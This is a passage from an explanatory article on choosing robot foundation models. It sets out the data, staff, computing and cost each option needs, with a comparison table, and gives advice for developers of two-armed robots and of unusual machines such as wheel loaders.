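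For now, combining the two kinds of model may work better than choosing between them. Galbot's team had Astra correct the target and move the gripper into a good position before π0.5 took over, and the pair succeeded on 48% of attempts at a selection of RoboDojo tasks. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) left out the VLA and gave Astra a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place and opening a drawer. The humanoid tidied a kitchen it had never seen. Astra didn't have to control each joint, but someone had to build every skill first.

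### What the developer has to supply

| Option | Data | Engineers | Computers for the model | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pi API (waitlist) | Demonstrations from the developer's robot | Someone to connect the robot and collect data | None for the hosted service | No public price |
| Dream-1 | None to start; some demonstrations for fine-tuning | Someone to connect the robot | None | From $3 an hour |
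| Dexmal | Demonstrations, plus corrections and failures if needed | Someone to connect the robot and collect data | None for the hosted service | Not found |
| π0 and π0.5 | Often 1–20 hours for π0 | Someone who can train and run a model | For training and for running the robot | Free to download; the developer pays for computers and staff |
| Praxis-1 | Not found | Not found | Probably the developer's own, after release | Not found |
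| GPT-6 Astra | None required | A programmer, though Astra can write much of the code | None | About $5 per attempt in one test |

A developer with an ordinary two-armed robot could start with Dream-1, since a day's trial costs $24 and might show that the task needs no training. If the trial fails, the developer can record demonstrations and use them with another service or with π0.5. A factory that can't let camera images leave the building should start with π0.5.

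The owner of an unusual machine, such as a wheel loader, has fewer choices. Google's open reasoning model or Astra could plan the work, but they plan too slowly to steer the machine while it moves. The realistic options are to hire someone who can fine-tune π0.5 or to join Physical Intelligence's waitlist. Waitlist applicants have to describe what they want to build, according to 钛媒体.
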